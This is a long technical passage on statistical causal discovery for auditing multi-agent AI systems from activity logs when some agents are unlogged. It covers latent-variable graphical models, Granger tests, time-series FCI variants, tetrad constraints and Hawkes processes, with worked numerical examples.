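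If μξ < ½, no small change to the links can match a small change to the hidden influences. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the five-agent example, μ = 2 and ξ = 0.8, so μξ = 1.6, but the method still finds the right split. A population with links only between isolated pairs and one evenly spread hidden cause would need 63 agents to satisfy the condition.

### What the theorem guarantees

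Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−p) for p logged agents, the method finds exactly the right links, their signs, and the number of hidden influences. This requires the number of rows n to be at least a constant times p/ξ⁴. The weakest link and the weakest hidden influence must also stand out from the noise, which is proportional to √(p/n). For a suitable γ, μ⁴p can replace p/ξ⁴, so far fewer rows are needed when a hidden cause reaches hundreds of agents.

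The theorem describes how the requirements grow, but it is unsuitable for planning a log. It requires a stricter limit on μξ, and that limit depends on the covariance matrix. For almost uncorrelated agents, the limit is 1/54, and a population with one evenly spread hidden cause and isolated pairs of links would need about 46,700 agents to meet it. The constant in front of p/ξ⁴ is then about 10¹³.

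The simulations by Chandrasekaran and colleagues are a better guide. They linked 36 observed variables either in a ring, with two or three hidden variables added, or in a six-by-six grid, with one added. Each hidden variable was tied to a random 80% of the observed ones. In 50 trials at each sample size, the method recovered the exact links and rank when it had enough samples. None of these models had a hidden variable tied to only two others.

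They also analysed the monthly returns of 84 large companies from 1990 to 2007, which gives 216 rows. Their model had five hidden variables and 135 links, while an ordinary sparse model had 646 links. The hidden-variable model also fitted better, with fewer parameters. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Gaussian with the sample covariance, a measure of misfit, was 17.7, compared with 44.4 for the sparse model. Some of its strongest links joined obvious competitors, such as AT&T and Verizon. These results support the idea that a few market-wide forces explain most of the correlation between shares, but they can't show that the 135 links are right, because nobody knows the true links.

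Lauritzen and Meinshausen (2012), in *Discussion*, give a reason to doubt the original links. They fitted the same data with a variant that fixes the number of hidden variables in advance, and obtained 136 links, of which 77 matched the original ones. When they refitted this variant to 2,000 random resamples of the months, only 28 links appeared in more than half of the resamples, though 25 of those were also in the original graph. They suspected that the original method would behave similarly. An auditor could resample a log in the same way, preferably by whole days so that neighbouring hours stay together, and report only the links that appear in most resamples.

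A more basic problem is that the theorem doesn't cover a table of hourly agent failures. Wainwright notes that for variables that aren't Gaussian, such as yes-or-no outcomes, conditional independence does not translate directly into zeros in the precision matrix. The theorem also assumes independent rows, as does the basic form of FCI.

### The dispute over sample size and usefulness

Six comments accompanied the 2012 paper, and several objected to the number of samples its method needs. Methods for complete data can find the links with far fewer samples than variables. Candès and Soltanolkotabi (2012), in *Discussion*, put the requirement very roughly at d⁴p with hidden variables and d² log p without, where d is the most links any variable has. For 100 agents with at most three links each, that is 8,100 compared with 41, before multiplying by unknown constants. They asked whether the method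 could do as well as the graphical lasso when nothing is hidden, so that using it as a precaution would have no drawback.

In *Rejoinder*, Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012) argue that n must grow with p to estimate L accurately, because the error in the sample covariance matrix is about √(p/n). They concede that finding only the links might take fewer rows, which their analysis doesn't rule out. They are less hopeful that checking for hidden influences can be a precaution that needs no extra data, because ruling them out may take much more data than finding links in a complete log.

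Ren and Zhou (2012), in *Discussion*, propose a simpler procedure that may suit an auditor who wants only the direct links. It first estimates a sparse matrix and then deletes the small entries. It can find much weaker links, because its threshold depends on √((log p)/n) instead of √(p/n). But it also requires every entry of L to be small. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this assumption quite stringent in their rejoinder, and it fails when a hidden cause affects only a few agents. It may be reasonable for 100 agents on one base model, since the entries in the earlier calculation were only 0.01.

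Giraud and Tsybakov (2012), in *Discussion*, question whether modelling the hidden variables helps. They generated sparse models with 30 variables, hid three chosen at random from those with links, and drew 30 samples. Over 100 simulations, an estimator with a low-rank part did no better than one without it, though they used their own regression-based estimator rather than the paper's convex program. They also note that nobody can check the conditions on ξ and μ from the data.

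Yuan (2012), in *Discussion*, found the opposite with 198 observed variables and two hidden ones, each linked to all 198. Both the original method and Yuan's version, which directly limits the number of hidden variables, recovered the links clearly better than the graphical lasso. Yuan's version did slightly better than the original, but it can reach different solutions from different starting points.

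In their rejoinder, Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two simulations to the choice of hidden variables. Giraud and Tsybakov hid random members of a graph whose variables had few links on average, so the hidden ones may well have affected only a few others. They also had only as many samples as variables, so comparing the simulations can't show which difference was responsible. Still, the rejoinder's explanation fits the theory, and the contrast applies to agents. An unlogged agent picked at random from a large population is like one of Giraud and Tsybakov's hidden variables, and a shared base model is like one of Yuan's. An auditor should therefore expect the method to help with shared base models but do little about randomly missing agents.

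Peng and Shen (2026), in *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models*, prove that for models close to independence, no method can reliably count the hidden influences of each sign with fewer than about p/ν² samples, where p is the number of agents and ν is the size of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of L. This settles part of the argument about sample size, since an auditor who wants that count needs the number of rows, n, to grow with the number of agents. Their guarantee of exact recovery needs n to grow with p², which leaves a large gap between the lower bound and the guarantee.

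Peng and Shen also give conditions that an analyst could check from a known model, but these are very restrictive. In the simplest version, each agent's covariances with all the others must add up to no more than about 1% of its variance. Agents that share a base model would exceed this limit many times over.

### Budgets and the opposite sign

Leaving out a hidden variable subtracts a low-rank matrix from S. Peng and Shen show that conditioning on a sum, or holding it roughly constant, adds one. Their example is brain imaging, where subtracting the average signal from every region creates negative correlations that weren't in the raw data. An analyst who subtracts the population's average activity from each agent's column to remove a platform-wide influence could create the same kind of correlations in an agent log.

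A shared budget has a similar effect, because it discourages the agents from all being busy at once. Suppose the five agents share a budget that adds 0.2 to every entry of their precision matrix. The entries for the nine unlinked pairs change from −0.09 to +0.11, so those pairs now appear to compete, and the entry for agents 1 and 2 changes from −0.39 to −0.19. The 2012 estimator does not allow L to have negative eigenvalues, so it would have to include false links or several spurious hidden influences to explain the nine pairs. Peng and Shen's estimator penalises positive and negative eigenvalues equally, so it can represent the budget directly.

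If a budget and a hidden cause affect the agents in the same proportions, neither estimator could separate them, because only their difference appears in the data. If the budget added 0.09 instead of 0.2, the two effects would cancel and only the true link would appear in the log.

Peng and Shen's estimator also gives less weight to rows far from the average, because a few corrupted rows can look like an extra hidden influence. This would protect an analysis from a logging fault, but it would also give less weight to real bursts of activity, when agents may influence one another most.

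### Links without arrows

A link in S does not show which agent influences which, or even that either influences the other. The matrix describes each pair with all the other agents held fixed, and holding a collider fixed (an agent that both influence) can create a link between them.

Take the two research agents, A and B, who send findings to a writer, C. Let C = A + B + noise, where A, B and the noise are independent with variance 1. Yu and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders*, give the general formula for a linear system without loops:

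S = (I − B)ᵀ N⁻¹ (I − B)

Here the matrix B contains the direct effects between logged agents, and N contains the variances of their noise. For the research team,

| S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The entry for A and B is 1, which corresponds to an adjusted correlation of −0.5. The method would link these two unrelated agents even with perfect knowledge of the hidden variables. FCI also tests A and B with nothing held fixed, so it would not link them if there were no widespread hidden cause.

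Yu and Honorio recover the arrows from S under an extra assumption about noise. Their algorithm finds the agent with the smallest diagonal entry and treats it as influencing no other agent. In this example, that agent is C, whose diagonal entry is 1. Dividing the rest of C's row by −1 gives the effects of A and B on C, both correctly equal to 1. The algorithm then deletes C's column from the data, estimates S again and repeats until one agent remains. The number of samples must grow with the larger of s log p and rp, where s is the number of nonzero entries in S and r is the number of hidden variables.

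The weakness is that diagonal entries depend on units. If someone recorded the writer's activity in units twice as large, halving its values, its diagonal entry would rise from 1 to 4, while those of A and B would stay at 2. The algorithm would then pick A or B as the last agent. If it picked A, it would draw a backwards arrow from C to A and a false one from B to A. A writer's drafts and a researcher's searches have no natural common unit. In Yu and Honorio's simulations, with 10 to 30 observed variables and two hidden ones, the algorithm beat a method that ignores hidden variables. But the noise levels were nearly equal, which suits the algorithm, and the hidden effects were only a quarter as strong as the direct ones.

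### Removing widespread causes before a graph search

A safer way to get arrows may be to run the decomposition before FCI. The inverse of S is the covariance matrix that the logged agents would have if the hidden variables stayed fixed. For the research team, inverting the table above gives a covariance of exactly zero between A and B. An analyst could estimate S from a log with a shared base model, invert it, and give the result to FCI, which could again identify C as a collider. The decomposition would not be reliable with only three agents, so this method needs a log with many more. FCI's usual significance tests would also overstate the certainty of their results, because they don't account for errors in the estimate of S.

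Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning*, use the decomposition to narrow the search for a causal graph. They combine S and L into a list of candidate edges, which under their assumptions contains every true edge, and then fit the graph by continuous optimisation, considering only the pairs on the list. They keep information from L because a pair with a hidden common cause has an edge in their target graph, and discarding L could lose that edge.

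On data with hidden causes, the first step took 77.4% less time than an existing method but raised the F1 score by only 3.1%. The F1 score combines the share of inferred edges that are real with the share of real edges found. On the other datasets, the graphical lasso failed in 25 of 33 settings because the covariance matrices were too close to singular to invert reliably. Agents that copy one another would cause the same problem.

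None of this uses the order of events. Agent A's activity at nine o'clock may affect agent B's at ten, and treating each hour as a separate sample misses this effect. *ARMAX identification of low rank graphical models* (2025) describes the corresponding decomposition for time series, in which the inverse of the *spectrum*, a version of the covariance matrix for each frequency, is again a sparse matrix plus a low-rank one. This allows for delayed effects, so a platform change can count as one hidden cause even if agents respond to it at different speeds.

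## Inferring influence from past activity when some agents are unlogged

If A's activity at nine o'clock is correlated with B's at ten, B's later activity can't have caused A's. Timestamps can therefore rule out some directions of influence that a plain correlation can't. They are much less useful for ruling out hidden causes, because an unlogged agent may have affected A at nine and B at ten. In that case, A's activity predicts B's without influencing it.

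### Prediction without influence

The standard model for this kind of data is the *vector autoregressive (VAR) model*:

x_t = Mx_{t−1} + noise

Here x_t lists the activity of all the logged agents in time step t, as deviations from their averages. Each entry of the matrix M is one agent's effect on another in the next time step. Models with a longer memory add terms for x_{t−2} and earlier steps.

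The *Granger test* compares two predictions of B. One uses the recent past of every logged agent, and the other leaves out A's past. If the squared errors add up to E₁ with A's past and E₀ without it, the analyst computes

F = ((E₀ − E₁)/p) / (E₁/(n − k))

where p is the number of past steps of A, n is the number of time steps and k is the number of coefficients in the larger model. A large F means that A's past improves the prediction by more than chance would, so A *Granger-causes* B. Gerhardus (2021), in *Characterization of Causal Ancestral Graphs for Time Series with Latent Confounders*, names two central limits of this approach. It requires that no hidden series affects two logged ones, and it can't in general handle influence that acts within a single time step.

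A small example shows how badly a hidden cause can mislead the test. Suppose an unlogged orchestrator H issues a random amount of work every hour. A reacts one hour later and B two hours later:

A_t = 0.8H_{t−1} + noise

B_t = 0.8H_{t−2} + noise

All variances are 1, and H's demands are independent from hour to hour. A's activity in the previous hour is A_{t−1} = 0.8H_{t−2} + noise, so its covariance with B_t is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The regression coefficient is also 0.64, because A has variance 1. Adding B's own past to the regression doesn't change this coefficient, because B's past reflects only older demands.

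In a 300-hour log, this coefficient would be about 14 standard errors from zero. B's past doesn't predict A, so the analyst would draw a one-way arrow from A to B, even though throttling A would have no effect on B. The staggered instruction checks on Moltbook could easily create this pattern.

Hidden causes don't always make such a large share of the reported links false. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) reports simulations with three series and several confounders. With all the confounders hidden, 12.9% of the links that VAR regression reported were false. For PCMCI, a conditional-independence search that also assumes no hidden causes, 6.2% were false, compared with 4.5% when it could use the confounders. These rates depend on how the benchmark generated its confounders and can be higher in other cases, such as the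 orchestrator example, where the only reported link is false.

### What the regression matrix contains

Geiger, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components*, start from the system that an analyst would see if nothing were hidden. Let h_t be the activity of the hidden agents. Then

x_t = T_OO x_{t−1} + T_OH h_{t−1} + noise

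h_t = T_HO x_{t−1} + T_HH h_{t−1} + noise

The four blocks make up the full transition matrix. T_OO contains the direct effects between logged agents, T_OH the effects of hidden agents on logged ones, and T_HO the effects in the opposite direction. An ordinary regression of x_t on x_{t−1} doesn't estimate T_OO. It estimates

T_OO + T_OH R

where R contains the coefficients of the best prediction of the hidden agents' activity from the logged agents' activity in the same step. A logged agent that is a good clue to a hidden one therefore gets credit for the hidden agent's effects.

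Geiger and colleagues give an example with two logged series and one hidden series, which affects the first with strength 0.5 and the second with strength 0.8. The second series has no effect on the first, but the regression estimates an effect of 0.35. This follows from the formula, because the best prediction of the hidden series gives the second series a weight of about 0.69, and 0.5 × 0.69 is about 0.35. The first series does affect the second, with strength 0.1, which the regression estimates as 0.08. An auditor who ranked the two links by estimated strength would put the false one first.

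The paper's theorems show when the logged data determine T_OO despite the hidden series. There must be no more hidden series than logged ones, and one of two further conditions must hold.

### Bursts that reveal their origin

The first condition is that the noise terms are independent of one another and not Gaussian. The orchestrator example shows why this helps. Suppose H, A and B each have rare, large bursts of their own. A burst by H raises A and, an hour later, raises B by the same amount. A burst that starts with A has no effect on B. On a plot of A_{t−1} against B_t, the extreme points would lie along a diagonal line and the two axes.

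If A influenced B with strength 0.64 and nothing were hidden, every burst by A would precede a burst by B 0.64 times as large. The extreme points would then lie either along a shallower line or along the vertical axis. With Gaussian noise, both systems would produce the same elliptical cloud.

The plot alone doesn't quite settle the matter. It would look the same if A influenced B and a hidden cause exactly cancelled the effect of some of A's bursts. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that, in data without time order, hidden causes undermine the basic non-Gaussian argument and leave this kind of ambiguity. Geiger and colleagues use time order to get a unique answer. They form

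r_t = x_t − U₁x_{t−1} − U₂x_{t−2}

and choose the matrices U₁ and U₂ so that r_t is uncorrelated with x_{t−2} and x_{t−3}. This removes the distant past and leaves only a few recent shocks. A shock that starts in a logged agent appears in that agent first, with weight 1, and one step later with weights T_OO − U₁. A shock that starts in a hidden agent appears in only one step. When the shocks are independent and non-Gaussian, an older theorem about mixtures makes it possible to recover the weights up to scale. The known weight of 1 fixes the scale, and adding U₁ gives T_OO.

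For each hidden agent that affects at least two logged agents, the same argument recovers which ones it affects and in what proportions. An auditor could use this to see that one hidden agent affects B and C but not D.

The proof excludes some special systems, which randomly drawn coefficients would produce with probability zero. The orchestrator example is one of them, because H has no memory and logged activity gives no information about H's latest demand. Such systems may be more common among agents than that probability suggests, since an unlogged agent that starts each task with an empty context might have no memory by design.

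### Hidden agents that nobody influences

The second condition is that logged agents don't influence hidden ones, so T_HO is zero. The noise can then be Gaussian, but the analyst gets a list of candidates for T_OO instead of one answer.

The simplest case has one logged and one hidden agent. Let b be the effect of the logged agent's activity on its own next step, and e the same for the hidden agent. The log's covariances determine a quadratic equation,

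q² − (b + e)q + be = 0

whose two solutions are b and e. If b = 0.3 and e = 0.9, the analyst learns both numbers but not which belongs to the logged agent. With K logged agents, the corresponding matrix equation can have as many solutions as there are ways to choose K items from 2K. Two agents give up to 6 candidates, and ten give up to 184,756.

If the logged agent also influences the hidden one, the last term becomes be − cd, where c and d are the effects in the two directions. With c = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the solutions change to about 0.23 and 0.97, neither of which is the true value of 0.3.

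### Results on data and the fit to agents

Geiger and colleagues wrote one algorithm for each condition. The first represents the noise as a mixture of Gaussian distributions and alternates between estimating the hidden activity and the transition matrix. With two logged series and one hidden series, its error in long simulated logs was much smaller than Granger regression's. The second algorithm solves for U₁ and U₂ and then for the candidates. Even with one logged series, it needed at least 1,000 time steps (about six weeks of hourly data) for reasonable estimates. That result also overstates the method's accuracy, because the score used whichever candidate was closest to the truth.

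In the only test on real data, the first algorithm showed no advantage over plain Granger regression. Geiger and colleagues took 340 monthly prices of cheese, butter and milk, hid the milk prices, and tried to recover the effects between the other two. They treated a regression on all three series as the truth. The first algorithm's average error was 0.075, compared with 0.066 for Granger regression.

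Under the paper's assumptions, r_t is independent of x_{t−2} and everything earlier, which an analyst can test in the log. The dairy data failed this test, probably because prices depended on more than one previous month. An auditor should run the test before trusting either algorithm, although passing it wouldn't prove that the model is right.

Agent logs probably meet the non-Gaussian condition fairly well, since hourly action counts often contain many zeros and a few large bursts. Wider time steps weaken this advantage, because a daily total of thousands of small independent actions is close to Gaussian. The theorem also requires the noise to have the same distribution in every step. This is a more serious problem, because counts usually vary more in busy hours than in quiet ones.

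The second condition is much harder to defend because unlogged agents often read what logged agents write. An orchestrator usually looks at the results of one task before assigning the next, and the agents that turned a package cache into a message board read one another's entries. One-way influence is more plausible for a business calendar or a provider's release schedule. The limit on the number of hidden series is also doubtful on open platforms, where an outsider may log only a small share of the activity.

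In earlier work cited by Geiger and colleagues, Jalali and Sanghavi assumed that logged series have few links to one another and that each hidden series affects many logged ones. These assumptions resemble those of the Gaussian decomposition. *LUCID* (2026) treats hidden causes as a nuisance to detect and correct for. It also describes LCCI, which reconstructs hidden components from the logged series and adds the system-wide ones to the log as extra columns.

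### The smallest hidden network

*Learning Vector Autoregressive Models with Latent Processes* (Salehkaleybar, Etesami and colleagues, 2017) studies hidden agents that receive input from logged ones. The paper assumes that hidden agents don't influence one another in loops, and that no hidden agent's activity carries over into its own next step, so a signal that enters the hidden part of the system must leave it within a fixed number of steps.

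A regression on several past steps can therefore reveal hidden paths. The effects at a delay of one step are T_OO, at two steps T_OH T_HO, and at three steps T_OH T_HH T_HO. For example, if A affects B after three steps, the path runs through two hidden agents.

The regression also picks up the hidden agents' own variation, which can create false effects. Salehkaleybar and colleagues derive a limit on this error. In the orchestrator example, if a second hidden agent accounts for B's extra hour of delay, the limit is about 1.1. The coefficient of 0.64 is below this limit, so it isn't evidence that A influences B. The method works best when hidden agents mostly pass on what they receive and add little variation of their own.

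The next step is to find the smallest hidden network that explains the path lengths. Suppose logged agents A and B each affect both C and D after two steps. Four hidden relays could produce these effects, but so could one relay that takes input from A and B and passes it to C and D. Salehkaleybar and colleagues prove what an analyst can recover from correct path lengths under several structural conditions.

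| Condition on the hidden network | What the path lengths determine |
|---|---|
| The hidden agents and their links to logged ones form a directed tree, and every hidden agent has at least two parents and two children | The whole hidden network |
| The hidden agents form a directed tree, each has a logged parent that feeds no other hidden agent, and each one at the end of a branch has a logged child that it shares with no other such agent | The hidden tree and the logged agents it affects, plus a list of the logged agents that feed it, which may include false entries |
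| At most one hidden path of each length runs between any two logged agents | Every network with the fewest possible hidden agents |

For the last case, their algorithm gives each path its own hidden relays, then merges relays as long as this leaves the path lengths unchanged. Without any such condition, finding a smallest network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large system.

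Salehkaleybar and colleagues tested the approach on small economic data sets by hiding one series at a time, namely US investment, butter prices and West German disposable income. Each time, the method recovered the links they treated as correct, which came from a VAR model of all the series in the data set. An influence from outside the data set could therefore have caused errors in both models.

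The smallest network that explains the log gives an auditor a lower bound on the number of unlogged agents. The method suits an outside service that receives requests from logged agents and returns results. It would miss a human operator who gives orders without reading any replies, because no path leads from a logged agent to that person.

### Conditional-independence search over time

Basic FCI needs independent rows. Time-series versions treat each agent at each time step as a separate variable, so ten agents over three steps become 30 nodes. They assume *causal stationarity*, meaning that the relation between A_{t−1} and B_t is the same for every t.

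*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes two of these algorithms. Entner and Hoyer's tsFCI (2010) uses time order to put an arrowhead at the later end of every edge between time steps. When it orients an edge, it orients the same edge at other times in the same way. Malinsky and Spirtes's SVAR-FCI (2018) also copies edge deletions to other times. If a test separates A_{t−1} from B_t, the algorithm removes the edge between them and immediately removes the edge between A_{t−2} and B_{t−1} as well.

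An agent's own past can help these algorithms reveal a hidden cause. Suppose that A in the orchestrator example has some memory:

A_t = 0.5A_{t−1} + 0.8H_{t−1} + noise

with less noise, so that A's variance is still 1. A_{t−2} and B_t are then uncorrelated, but they have a correlation of −0.48 once the analyst holds A_{t−1} fixed. A_{t−1} must therefore be a collider, and the search returns A_{t−1} ↔ B_t, which correctly indicates a hidden common cause. If A influenced B with strength 0.64 and nothing were hidden, A_{t−2} and B_t would have a correlation of 0.32, which would disappear given A_{t−1}. The Granger test reports a link from A to B in both systems, while the search can distinguish them with only two logged agents.

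This depends on H having no memory. If the orchestrator's demand for speed lasts all day, it connects A's activity in every earlier hour to B_t, and no logged variable blocks the connection. In a log of only A and B, every pair of variables then stays joined, and the edge remains A_{t−1} o→ B_t. Persistent hidden causes are probably normal for agents, since instructions and model versions usually last much longer than an hour.

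### Why strong habits hide links

Most agents' activity depends on what they were doing an hour earlier. This *autocorrelation* makes real links harder to detect. Suppose A's activity is random, with variance 1, and

B_t = 0.9B_{t−1} + 0.3A_{t−1} + noise

where the noise also has variance 1. B's long memory makes its total variance about 5.7, so the correlation between A_{t−1} and B_t is only 0.13. A test at the 1% level would detect it in roughly a third of 300-hour logs. If the test holds B_{t−1} fixed, the correlation rises to 0.29 and the test almost always detects it. FCI starts with nothing held fixed, so it usually deletes this edge before it reaches the better test.

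The missing link can then lead to a false one. In an example by Gerhardus and Runge, SVAR-FCI often removed a real link at a delay of one step and kept a false link at two steps. With the real link gone, the method no longer tried holding fixed the variable that would have explained the false link.

Gerhardus and Runge designed LPCMCI to avoid this. It looks early for direct causes, including each agent's own past, and holds the known ones fixed in every later test. It also skips test sets containing variables already found to have no influence on the pair. After a first round, it restores all the edges, keeps the causes it has found and starts again. Given perfect tests, its output is correct under the usual assumptions and doesn't depend on the order of the columns.

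LPCMCI was compared with SVAR-FCI on simulated systems in which 30% of the series were hidden. With strong autocorrelation and four preliminary rounds, LPCMCI's recall of edge marks was more than 40 percentage points higher for links within a time step and about 10 points higher for delayed links. Without autocorrelation, the basic version of LPCMCI performed about as well as SVAR-FCI. On discrete variables, LPCMCI had no advantage and did worse with more preliminary rounds, so it may not help with yes-or-no failure records.

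One test of LPCMCI used Bavarian rivers, where some of the influences are already known. Water from the Iller reaches the Danube station within about a day, while the Isar joins the Danube downstream of the station. Rain affects all three rivers and acts as an unlogged common cause. LPCMCI correctly found the link from the Iller to the Danube and connected the Iller and the Isar with a bidirected edge, as expected from their shared rain. But with three or four rounds, it also drew an arrow from the Isar to the Danube station, which is impossible because water doesn't flow upstream.

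In *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, Reiser (2022) tested LPCMCI on each of 4,000 simulated systems. Each system had 11 series, three of them hidden, and 500 time steps.

| Type of link | Drawn links that were correct | Correct links found | Drawn marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A series and its own past | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Two series in the same step | 60% | 77% | 34% |
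| Two series in different steps | 38% | 39% | 27% |

The last row matters most for delayed influence between agents, and its results are poor. This is partly because of the significance level, which Reiser tuned to 26% to balance missed and false links. At that level, each test of two unrelated variables had about a one-in-four chance of finding a dependence. A stricter level would have produced fewer false links but missed more real ones. Reiser suggests using the output to choose experiments, which seems about right for agent logs too.

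### Relations that the algorithms miss

Even with unlimited data, the three algorithms miss some relations that the log determines. Gerhardus proved this by working out which graphs a stationary system can produce when some series are hidden and the graph covers only a few time steps. The algorithms allow some graphs that no such system could produce, so they leave circles that an analyst could resolve.

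For example, suppose A influences B within the same hour, and B's activity also depends on its own activity in the previous hour. A's activity is correlated from one hour to the next, either because A's past influences its present or because a hidden cause affects A in both hours. The algorithms return A_{t−1} o→ A_t, which allows either explanation. But under stationarity, such a hidden cause would have to recur between every pair of successive hours, and the repeated causes would make B_{t−1} and A_t dependent even with A_{t−1} held fixed. If the two are independent in the log once A_{t−1} is held fixed, A's past must influence its present.

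Gerhardus also found that SVAR-FCI's extra deletions can lose information. With perfect tests, SVAR-FCI never orients more edges than the general version of tsFCI and sometimes orients fewer, although Malinsky and Spirtes expected the deletions to help orient more. LPCMCI has the same limitation. In practice, both may do better on short logs because they run fewer or stronger tests.

Gerhardus gives a complete algorithm, which runs tsFCI and lists every graph that fits its output. For each graph, it builds the corresponding system across all time, hides the unlogged series again and checks whether this produces the same graph. It then outputs the marks shared by all the graphs that pass. Listing the graphs limits how many agents the algorithm can handle. An existing listing method became too slow at about 15 to 20 variables, and ten agents over two time steps make 20. Time order rules out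 some graphs in advance, so the limit may be somewhat higher here.

The check requires reducing an infinite graph to a few time steps, which could involve searching infinitely many paths. Gerhardus, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Projecting infinite time series graphs to finite marginal graphs using number theory*, turn this search into equations in whole numbers that a computer can solve in finite time. This makes the check possible but doesn't shorten the list of graphs.

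No later algorithm appears to close the gap efficiently. TS-ICD, from *From Temporal to Contemporaneous Iterative Causal Discovery* (2023), learns the same kind of graph as SVAR-FCI. More general orientation rules might help, but whether the known rules are complete when variables fall into ordered tiers, such as time steps, is still open according to *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025). The tutorial *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) still presents LPCMCI, SVAR-FCI and tsFCI as the methods for hidden confounding, and notes that the computation they require usually limits them to modest numbers of variables.

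### Time steps that are too long

*Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (Gong, Yao et al., 2023) points out that a cause and its later effect can look simultaneous in recorded data. This happens easily with agents if the analyst counts actions per hour, because agents often respond in seconds or minutes.

Suppose B copies every action of A five minutes later and performs an equal number of actions on its own. If A acts at random times, 55 out of 60 copies fall in the same hour as the original. A's and B's counts for the same hour then have a correlation of 0.65. The correlation between A's count in one hour and B's count in the next, adjusted for B's past counts, is only about 0.08. A Granger test on 300 hours of data would usually fail to detect this correlation, so A would appear to have no influence on B even though it causes half of B's actions.

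SVAR-FCI and LPCMCI can detect the dependence within the hour, but the timestamps no longer help to orient it, so the analyst must again rely on colliders and other agents. Long steps can also create feedback loops, which these algorithms don't allow.

Shorter steps avoid this problem but add many more variables. With one-minute steps, covering a four-hour delay takes 240 past steps for each agent. Ten agents would give 2,410 variables, counting the current step. In Gerhardus and Runge's simulations, all the methods became less accurate on delayed links as the maximum delay grew. Methods that use the exact times of events may be better suited to agents that respond at very different speeds.

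### Agents that change during the log

All these methods assume that the system stays the same throughout the log. A model update can break this assumption. Suppose two unrelated agents, A and B, run on the same model, and an update halfway through a 300-hour log raises the average activity of both by one standard deviation. High values of A then tend to come before high values of B because both occur in the second half. After adjustment for B's own past, the correlation is 0.17, which a test at the 1% level would detect more often than not. The same is true in the other direction, so the analyst could easily conclude that the two agents influence each other.

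Subtracting each agent's average, calculated separately for the periods before and after the update, removes this false link. It doesn't correct for any change the update makes in how the agents respond to one another. Suppose A is a reviewer whose comments raise B's activity by 0.5 before the update and lower it by 0.5 afterwards. A single regression on the whole log would give an effect close to zero.

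If the log records the model version, the analyst can divide it at each update and fit the parts separately, though each part will have less data. *Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data* (2026) describes methods that look directly for links that differ between two periods. An auditor could use them to check whether an update changed the influence between agents. Gradual changes are harder because there is no clear date at which to divide the log. Chirper.ai's agents drifted away from their backstories over months, and an agent that keeps adding to its memory may change a little with every task.

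An operator can often run the same group of agents many times, which is an advantage over studying economies or rivers. According to *Orientability of Causal Relations in Time Series using Summary Causal Graphs* (2025), an analyst can relax the assumption of stationarity when several independent runs are available. With 290 runs, for example, the analyst could compare A's third action with B's fourth across all of them, without assuming that the same relation holds later in the task. To keep the runs independent, the operator has to clear the agents' memory and any shared files between runs.

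## Finding unlogged agents from event times

Most of the methods so far can show that something unlogged is influencing the logged agents, but not which ones it affects. The low-rank part of a precision matrix, for example, gives only the number of hidden influences. Examining small groups of agents can reveal more, because one hidden agent that drives several logged ones leaves a recognisable pattern in their covariances. An analyst can look for this pattern in hourly counts or in the exact times of events.

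### One hidden cause behind four agents

Suppose an unlogged orchestrator drives four logged agents that have no other connection. All variances are 1, and the orchestrator's correlations with the agents (its *loadings*) are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The covariance of two agents is the product of their loadings, so σ₁₂ = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. There are three ways to split the agents into two pairs, and all three give the same product:

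σ₁₂σ₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168

σ₁₃σ₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168

σ₁₄σ₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products agree because each one multiplies the same four loadings. Statisticians call these equalities *tetrad constraints*, and an analyst can test them without seeing the orchestrator. Three agents would not be enough, because three loadings can usually be chosen to fit any three positive covariances.

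Suppose a second hidden agent drives only agents 1 and 2 and adds 0.1 to σ₁₂. The first product rises to 0.198 and the other two stay at 0.168. The analyst can tell that either pair (1, 2) or pair (3, 4) has an extra link, but not which, since adding about 0.054 to σ₃₄ would have the same effect. An arrow from agent 1 to agent 2 with strength 0.1 would produce a similar pattern, because the other two products would both rise to 0.187 and remain equal.

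These differences are small. In a 300-hour log, the standard error of the difference between 0.198 and 0.168 is about 0.03, as large as the difference. A test at the 1% level would need roughly three months of hourly data to have a 50% chance of detecting this difference.

A tetrad constraint also limits the rank of a matrix. If the first row contains σ₁₃ and σ₁₄ and the second contains σ₂₃ and σ₂₄, the second row is 7/8 of the first. The matrix therefore has rank 1, so a single variable can account for all the covariance of agents 1 and 2 with agents 3 and 4. *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (Jin and Huang, 2025) uses a general version of this result, which is that in a linear system without loops, the rank of the covariance matrix between two groups of variables normally equals the smallest number of variables that block every connection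 between the two groups.

### A model of event times

A *Hawkes process* is a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. The rate at which agent i acts at time t is

λ_i(t) = μ_i + Σ_j Σ_s φ_ij(t − s)

where s runs over the times of agent j's past events. The constant μ_i is the rate at which agent i would act without any prompting. The function φ_ij(u) is the amount by which an event of agent j still raises agent i's rate after a time u, and it is zero throughout if j does not influence i directly.

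For example, suppose B normally posts twice an hour, and its response to A is φ = 3e^(−6u), with u in hours. Each post by A raises B's rate from 2 to 5 posts an hour, and half of the increase is gone after about seven minutes. The area under φ is 3/6, so each post by A triggers half a post by B on average. Activity grows without limit if the agents trigger too many events in one another, so the matrix of these averages for each pair of agents must have its largest eigenvalue below 1.

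This model suits logs of posts, calls and replies because such a log is already a list of agents and times. The analyst doesn't have to group events into hourly counts, which can put a cause and its effect in the same hour. The model also allows agents to influence one another in loops, since every event comes before the events it triggers. Other researchers have used Hawkes processes to model contact-centre conversations and the popularity of tweets. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), which studies how long conversations last on a social network of AI agents, cites work on both.

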